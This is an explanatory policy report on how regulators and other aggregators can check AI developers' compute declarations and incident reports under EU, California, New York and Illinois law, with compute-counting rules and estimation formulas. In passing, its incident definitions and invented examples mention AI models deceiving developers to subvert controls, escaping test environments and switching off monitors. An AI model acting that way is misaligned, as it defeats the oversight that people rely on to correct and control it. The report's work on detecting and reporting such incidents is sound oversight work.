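# How a central aggregator can check and correct AI developers' compute declarations and incident reports

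## What developers must report, to whom, and how a report can be wrong

Companies that build the most powerful AI models must now report on them to public authorities. A compute declaration states how much computation a developer used, or plans to use, to train a model. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a model contributing to someone's injury or getting past a limit its operators had set. Both are filings. An aggregator receives filings from many developers, keeps them in one record and reports on the whole. The European Commission and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services are aggregators, and a private database of AI incidents would count too.

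An aggregator's basic difficulty is that the developer holds nearly all the facts. It owns or rents the chips and keeps the training logs, and the aggregator sees what the developer sends. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when writing *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that advises on how to measure compute. Among the makers of recent reasoning models, they could name only China's DeepSeek as having shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal talks with AI companies' employees.

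California's legislators accepted this imbalance on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the state's law as relying on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and empowering government bodies to verify what they disclose. It adds that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

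### Compute, thresholds and incidents

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are very large, so they are written as powers of ten such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is measured in FLOP per second.

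A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Legislators use compute as a proxy for how capable, and therefore how risky, a model is likely to be. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for using it. Capability has tended to rise with compute, and a developer can estimate the figure before anyone uses the model. Outsiders could in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them. They concede that the link between capability and compute in the main training phase has weakened, partly because newer models rely more on reasoning at the time of use.

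An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Each law defines its own subset of these events that must be reported, and these subsets are much narrower than the everyday meanings of "incident" and "near miss".

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a model with "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. The first is to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the condition or the developer knows that it will. This is the current rule, as reproduced on the Commission's *Article 52* page from the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

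Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's cumulative compute before the main training run starts, since they allocate their chips well before a large run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week notification period begins, and the Commission may receive a declaration for a model that does not exist yet. If the estimate is under, the developer has to keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold. The declaration gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describes the method, including any approximations. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

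A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue in the same filing that the model poses no systemic risk, but the developer carries the burden of proof. If the Commission agrees and the developer's information later turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, the developer must notify again. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it may designate that model too.

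The EU is looser about when incidents must be reported. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of systemic-risk models must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days. Reports go to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for such models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, or serious consequences for critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026, but developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

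### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That is ten times the EU figure. A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it in both places must notify the Commission, but SB 53 does not cover the model. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but all frontier developers must report incidents.

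The statute, as hosted by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's own internal use of the model. The Office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders who could spot a mistake will usually not see them.

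New York followed with the RAISE Act, which keeps California's thresholds but shortens the reporting deadline. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Developers report to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the 24-hour notice for threats to life does not replace the 72-hour report. A developer facing such a threat must file twice, with two different bodies.

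The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a similar law. Its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from reasonable belief alone, and developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

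| Where | Compute threshold | Incident report due | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Without undue delay | AI Office, national authorities where appropriate | In force |
| California | 10^26 operations | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York | 10^26 operations | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT | From 1 January 2027 |
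| Illinois | 10^26 operations | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |

What counts as a critical safety incident is nearly the same in all three states. The Illinois General Assembly lists four cases:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
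- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

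The first three cases require actual harm. On a plain reading, if an agent breaks into a stranger's server and injures nobody, the developer must report the break-in only if it fits the fourth case, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The fourth case is also the closest any of these state laws comes to requiring reports of near misses.

California sets a compute threshold but does not require developers to declare their compute. Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lets developers submit two things, incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Illinois requires large developers to file an annual disclosure statement that lists names, addresses, owners and contact people, but no figure for compute. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether they meet the threshold. A developer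 that wrongly places itself below 10^26 files nothing, and the aggregator has no reason to expect a report from it. For New York, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions. This is good advice, and the memorandum would be the natural first document to request in any later dispute.

### Federal reporting in the United States

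No federal statute deals specifically with incidents at AI developers, though general laws cover some of them. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data. But CNA explained in September 2026 that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there was no breach and no customer was injured.

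On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), published guidance on handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. It uses the Trump administration's official term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. A near miss falls short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance excludes actions by agents that an attacker has hijacked, for instance by planting malicious text where the agent will read it, because those actions count as instructed. Once developers have met their existing legal duties, they may share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA,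 but they don't have to. The federal definition is far broader than the states' because it requires no injury.

This could change soon. On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Mandatory incident reporting is among the options, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays, at third hand, a task force statement that goes further and describes reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The article mentions no mechanism for monitoring compliance and no sanction. An aggregator can do little with a duty that has no deadline or form, so it seems right to call federal reporting voluntary for now.

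The federal government once required compute declarations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Illinois law mirrors, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. The order also covered cloud companies that hosted clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, which gave the government a possible second source besides the developer. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, credits it with showing that such reporting is administratively workable. Nobody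 learned how accurate the reports would be if a developer tried to cheat.

### Four ways a filing can be wrong

Misreporting covers inaccurate, incomplete, late and missing filings, whether the cause is honest error or fraud. An aggregator that treats all these cases alike will handle most of them badly. The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

A report can be wrong because of an honest error. An engineer might calculate a model's compute using the 10,000 chips in the plan when only 8,000 were running, making the declared figure 25% too high. Or an incident report might name the wrong version of a model because two versions shared a test environment. The remedy is a quick amendment without blame, since a developer that expects punishment for admitting a mistake has a reason to leave it uncorrected. Under all three state laws, a developer "may" amend an incident report when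 it discovers more, but those provisions do not expressly require it to correct a report it learns was wrong. A separate provision of the Illinois Act, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects honest mistakes by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

When a developer omits a report, there may be no filing to amend. For example, a developer might estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP before training, correctly file nothing with the Commission, then use another 3 × 10^24 on further training after release without updating the total. The model is now at 1.2 × 10^25, and the Commission has not been told. Similarly, a team might log an agent's escape from its test environment as a software fault, so the people who handle legal reports never see it. Inviting corrections will not help, because neither developer thinks it has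 anything to correct. The aggregator has to look for omissions using information from outside the developer's filings. Reports from the public, which the state laws provide for, can supply such information.

A late filing can be accurate in every detail. Suppose a developer reserves chips in March for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP but notifies the Commission only in September, when training ends. The Commission has lost six months in which it could have asked questions. Incident reports can also come late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach in 2026. Correcting the record can't undo a delay. The aggregator needs evidence of when the developer knew, and what that evidence must show depends on when each law's deadline starts to run. For example, a developer might see strong signs of an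 incident on a Monday, open an internal inquiry and report three weeks later when the inquiry concludes. In California it could argue that it "discovered" the incident only at the end. That argument is much weaker in New York and Illinois, where the deadline runs from reasonable belief.

Short deadlines lead to more errors, though, because a developer writing 72 hours after the first alarm will know less than one writing after 15 days. An aggregator that wants early reports should expect revisions and should not treat them as admissions of wrongdoing.

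Fraud requires intent. For example, a developer might declare one training run under two model names so that each stays below 10^25 FLOP. Staff might also delete the log entries that show an agent switching off its monitor and describe the episode as a planned test, which would take it outside the fourth case in the state definitions. Amending the filing is not enough in either case. Someone has to establish what the developer knew by obtaining internal documents and giving the developer a hearing, and the aggregator then has to recheck everything else that developer has filed.

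The boundaries between these kinds of error are not always clear, since an omission becomes fraud if it is deliberate. The filing alone will rarely show whether it was. If a developer declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 4 × 10^25, the form looks the same whether an engineer dropped a factor of two by mistake or an executive ordered the lower figure.

For compute, the aggregators that Ansari surveyed in April 2026 could not reliably have spotted the discrepancy. The survey covered the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements, and found that all three relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. The finding bears mainly on the European Commission, whose enforcement powers were still four months from taking effect, because the executive order was no longer in force and the UK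 tests models by agreement with their developers, with no statutory duty. There was also no independent way to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant training run, or that they had not stayed under a threshold by splitting the training across reporting boundaries or by training one model on another's outputs.

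## What a compute declaration has to count

An aggregator needs a counting rule to tell whether a declared figure is wrong. Suppose two developers carry out identical training runs. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic. To save memory, both developers discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Only one developer counts the repeated operations. If the whole forward pass is repeated, that developer's total will be about a third higher. It might declare 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP where the other declares 9 × 10^24 (the numbers are invented). Both declarations would be honest, but only the higher one would exceed the EU threshold.

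The choice of which training stages to count used to matter less. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with policy writers at Google DeepMind, estimates that pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training is the main phase, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers now spend more of their compute on other stages, and someone must decide whether each stage counts toward the total.

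Four sets of rules differ on what a compute declaration has to count. Only the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have legal consequences. Three months earlier, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) presented a draft that differed on several items. Erben and colleagues proposed their own rules in a study for the Joint Research Centre. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives its recommendations in its *Issue Brief*. All four sets count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

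They start from different principles, though. The European Commission counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when testing the model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates. Erben and colleagues count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

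### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for material the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, and may be impossible to tell apart from other internet data. The AI Office had no such exemption in its draft, and expected developers to make a reasonable estimate even for synthetic data they had obtained from someone else.

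Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, that an auditor would struggle to work out which model wrote a given text, and that a firm generating data in-house should not fare worse than one that buys it. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

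In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Compute goes into training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student. The European Commission leaves out the teacher's training, and so do Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues would count running the teacher if it supplies "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, because they regard these as tied to the student's training. The distinction between soft labels and synthetic text looks weak, because a developer can store a teacher's soft labels for a fixed set of texts and reuse them on another student, just as it can reuse synthetic text. Their study lists distillation among the problems that need more work.

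### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to refine a model after pre-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Nobody disputes that the resulting parameter updates count, but they are only part of the computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute for reinforcement learning as the sum of three parts: generating the answers, running a reference model over them for comparison, and updating the parameters. By the usual approximations, these take 2, 2 and 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A developer that counted only the updates would declare 6 of every 10 operations, and a smaller share if it discarded many answers before training on the rest.

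The gap can be far wider. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, searched through possible future moves before choosing each one. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and that training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so parameter updates were less than 0.2% of the total. They count the search as well because the positions it generated depended on the program's current state, which is the reason for their second question.

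Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers of the model being trained. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model. Erben and colleagues would also exclude it, unless the two models train each other, but would count the compute used to run the reward model.

They would also spare developers from itemising operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Their example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. One stage of its post-training, which taught it to prefer useful answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. Itemising that stage would hardly help an aggregator determine whether the model had crossed a threshold.

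### Abandoned branches, repeated operations and combined models

Developers try many versions of a model and drop most of them. The Frontier Model Forum does not count compute used on the dropped versions, because the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. Erben and colleagues agree, comparing such experiments to insights from earlier research. The European Commission similarly excludes compute that improved a model only through lessons that people learned. The Commission and the Forum also exclude operations repeated to save memory, because these add nothing to what the model can do. So the developer at the start of this section, which declared 9 × 10^24, was following the EU's rule.

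Rule-makers disagree more about how to count models built from other models. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks and uses only some of them on each input, and a developer can assemble one from existing models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25, arguing that combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went in, which gives 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum would also count the total, provided the developer then trained the combined model as a whole. Erben and colleagues concede that their approach could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. They found no evidence of anyone doing so, but the Commission's rule is safer for an aggregator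 that cannot see the developer's internal work.

### Modifying another firm's model: the one-third rule

When a developer keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the running total. Another firm that trains the model further normally becomes the modified model's "provider", with the legal duties this brings, only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final text applies this test only to downstream firms, whereas the AI Office had proposed a similar one for a developer's own modifications.

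The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the original model had systemic risk, a firm that passes the one-third threshold must notify the European Commission of the modified version. The Commission expects few current modifications to be this large.

The test can give odd results. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2.6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission. If another firm does the same extra training instead, it uses 31% of the original compute, which is less than a third. That firm does not become a provider, and nobody notifies the Commission, even though the model took the same total compute. The AI Office's draft guidelines covered this case by requiring a modifier that knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure to add its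 own compute and compare the sum with 10^25. The final guidelines dropped this requirement.

A modifier may not know how much compute went into the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the European Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The lower value is very strict. For an original trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the actual compute is 3 × 10^24, about ninety times higher. Modifiers therefore have good reason to find out the original figure, and an error in the original developer's number can lead them to misjudge their own duties.

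### One model, two totals

The table compares the rules on the other items. "No rule" means the document has no specific provision, although a general principle may still settle the matter.

| Item | European Commission (final) | AI Office (draft) | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | In, unless public | In | Out if reusable | No rule |
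| Training a teacher | Out | No rule | Out | No rule |
| Training a reward model | Out | No rule | Out, with exceptions | No rule |
| Discarded branches | Out | Out if before the main run | Out | Out |
| Operations repeated to save memory | Out | No rule | Left out by its standard formula | Out |
| Mixture of existing models | Sum | Sum | Largest model only | Sum if trained together |

Now take a developer with the following records. All the numbers are invented.

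- Pre-training of the final model: 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Reinforcement learning, including generating the answers: 0.6 × 10^24
- Running a teacher to write private training text: 2.3 × 10^24
- Training that teacher: 30 × 10^24
- A branch the developer abandoned halfway: 2.0 × 10^24

The rules of Erben and colleagues count only the first two items. These total 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has nothing to declare. The European Commission's rules also count the compute for the teacher's text, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify. Neither set of rules counts the teacher's training or the abandoned branch. Counting every item would give 4.3 × 10^25.

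Small changes in method can reverse these results. If the teacher supplied soft labels instead of text, the study's total would also rise to 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer published the synthetic text, the Commission's total would fall to 8.8 × 10^24 under its exception for public data, even though the model would be the same. These differences don't come from measurement error, for which the Commission separately allows a margin of 30%. An aggregator that finds a gap of this size between two figures should check which rule each side used before suspecting fraud.

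### How much should a declaration leave out?

A narrow count is practical because a developer can take the figure from the records of the runs that produced the final model, without data from the supplier of a teacher or a dataset. Attribution is also a problem, which Erben and colleagues consider fundamental, because nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's compute ends up as ability in the student. According to Epoch AI, for example, the early distilled language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. A narrow count gives DistilBERT 3% of BERT's compute, which badly understates what it can do. Adding the teacher's training gives 103%, and counting this way would put every student of a large teacher over the threshold, however small or weak it was.

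Critics reply that a narrow count misses more compute each year. Epoch AI notes that distillation is becoming standard practice among leading developers, and that Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. In the invented example, even the Commission's total covers only about a quarter of the compute in the developer's records. Erben and colleagues partly agree, warning that any definition encourages developers to favour methods that formally comply but go uncounted.

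Under narrow counting, a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP still faces the threshold in its own right if the developer releases it. If the developer keeps the teacher for research and development, the teacher may fall outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and the aggregator may never hear of it. The Commission can still designate a powerful student model that falls below the threshold, but it has to notice the student first.

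Even a complete count of operations would not reveal some large gains in capability. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training that turned OpenAI's GPT-4o into o1 used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Together with more computation at the time of use, this training raised the score on a hard mathematics test from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine. Its own estimates leave out synthetic data generation.

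The narrow count therefore seems the better trigger for legal duties, since developers can apply it and an aggregator may be able to check it. But it is a poor record of how a model was developed. An aggregator could fix much of this by asking developers to list the excluded items separately. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, shows that this is feasible. It breaks down training compute by stage using the European Commission's method, gives a total of about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, and lists two preceding models separately at 5.1 × 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission does not require such a breakdown, and it warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If declarations were itemised, it could recalculate old totals under a new rule without going back to each developer.

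## Testing a declared compute figure by calculation

Once an aggregator knows which training stages a declaration has to count, it can check the arithmetic. Training compute can be estimated either from the chips used or from the sizes of the model and its training data. The two estimates draw on different records, so a mistake in one will often make them disagree.

The European Commission gives both formulas in its guidelines but lets developers use any method they like, so a declaration may contain only one estimate. The aggregator will then have to ask for the inputs to the other. It has the power to do this in the EU, where, as Erben and colleagues point out, developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation on their training compute, training time, model design and energy use, and hand it over on request. This duty also applies below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, where developers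 file no declaration.

### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based formula is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

The peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform, according to its maker. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, it is about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Training time is measured in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the research group fills gaps in its public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% for large runs.

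In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer of a small language model reported 370,000 H100 chip-hours (1.33 × 10^9 seconds). The Commission multiplies this time by a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is a guess. The same hours give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong line of the data sheet roughly doubles or halves the answer. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and these omissions alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

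The number of chips in use rarely stays constant. In a cluster of 100,000, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. Using averages loses little accuracy. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed every three hours, which lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

### Estimating from the model

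The parameter-based formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes twice as much work, which adds four.

Active parameters are those the model uses on a given token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who mistakenly used all the parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and might accuse an honest developer of hiding 95% of its compute.

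The number of training tokens includes repeats. In another of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, going through it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. A compute estimate based on the size of the dataset would be 164 times too low.

Some developers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers usually do when they state a chip's speed. If two figures differ by almost exactly a factor of two, the aggregator should first ask about the counting method and number formats.

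The formula covers only ordinary training. It leaves out the compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning, so a developer has to calculate each stage separately and add up the results.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues used the parameter-based formula to estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This implies 3.8 × 10^25 / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11), or about 15.6 trillion, training tokens.

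The simple formula leaves out part of the work of "attention", the mechanism by which a model relates each token in a text to the others. Attention takes more computation the longer the text is. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. A detailed calculation that allows for this gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the simple formula. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

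The hardware-based check starts from the 16,384 H100s that Meta used. Their combined peak speed is 16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the cluster would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 50% it would have needed 54 days, and at 30% about 90. Large training runs usually take two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so the figures are consistent. A claim to have trained such a model in 30 days would imply utilisation of about 90%, and at least one of the inputs would almost certainly be wrong.

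An aggregator should be careful if the developer supplies the utilisation figure. Engineers often calculate utilisation by taking the tokens processed per second, multiplying by six times the active parameters, and dividing by the cluster's peak speed:

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens / time) / (chips × peak speed)

If the aggregator calculates utilisation from the declared token count and puts it into the hardware-based formula, the chips, peak speed and time cancel out, leaving the other formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens. The two estimates will therefore agree even if the token count is false. It is more useful to check whether the utilisation is believable. If a developer reports a third of its real tokens but gives the true chips and training time, a utilisation of 40% will appear as about 13%, which is below the usual range and a reason to question the developer.

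### Which method should come first?

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Both positions make sense, since a regulator can demand utilisation logs and the operators of a private database can't.

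The European Commission's counting rules, however, exclude abandoned branches and repeated operations, which are hard to separate out in hardware logs because the logs include everything the chips did. Under these rules, it therefore seems best to use the parameter-based figure, stage by stage, as the main estimate, and to treat the hardware total as a ceiling that this estimate should not exceed by much.

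### How large a gap matters

No calculation gives the exact number of operations, so the aggregator has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. The European Commission asks for an estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total may be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The 30% error margin matters most near the threshold of 10^25. If the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 divided by 1.3), the true total could be over the threshold. For example, a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25, so its figure cannot by itself show that the model is under the threshold. Only a reported figure above about 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 divided by 0.7) shows that the model is over the threshold for any error within the margin.

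The margin also makes some dishonest declarations hard to detect. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, but it writes 9.3 × 10^24 in its documentation. It has broken the rule, because the lower figure is not its best judgement. But the two figures are within 30% of each other, and the aggregator can't tell from the declared figure what the developer's best estimate was.

Comparing the two methods with each other requires a wider tolerance. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the methods typically agreed and differed by a factor of two at most, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. This fits the Commission's 30% margin quite well. If one honest estimate is 30% too low and another is 30% too high, the larger is 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.9 times, the smaller.

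Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, they say the regulator could ask for a fuller justification and the inputs to each formula. Tenfold is a reasonable threshold for alleging non-compliance but much too high for asking questions. A developer could use 8 × 10^25 FLOP and declare 9 × 10^24, and the gap would still be less than tenfold. An aggregator could instead respond in stages, as in the table below. These responses are suggestions, and no law currently prescribes them.

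| Larger estimate divided by smaller | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.3 | Normal imprecision | Accept, unless a threshold lies between the two |
| 1.3 to 2 | Normal disagreement between methods | Ask what each figure counts and how the developer measured utilisation |
| 2 to 10 | More than the methods usually explain | Request logs, token counts and calculations for each stage |
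| Over 10 | Evidence of non-compliance, according to Erben and colleagues | Open an investigation |

### Energy use

Energy use provides a third estimate, because chips use electricity whether or not anyone reports their work. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring chip hours from the energy used in training, then applying the hardware-based formula. The energy data could come from the documentation the AI Act requires or from companies' environmental reporting, if it is detailed enough.

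Epoch AI estimates the power a training cluster draws by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's power rating, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other building overheads. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one accounts for roughly 1.4 kilowatts. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour. Crossing the EU threshold on H100s would therefore take about 10 gigawatt-hours, or about 8 at 50% utilisation and 13 at 30%. By the same method, training Llama 3.1 405B would have drawn about 22 megawatts and used some 37 gigawatt-hours in 68 days.

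A developer that reported using 37 gigawatt-hours of energy to train on H100s but declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need to explain why its compute figure was so low for that much energy. To convert energy into compute, the aggregator needs to know which chip was used, since newer chips usually do more operations for the same energy. The conversion also assumes that each chip draws its full rated power. If the real draw was lower, the same electricity would have powered more hours of training, so the estimate would be too low and under-declaration would be harder to detect.

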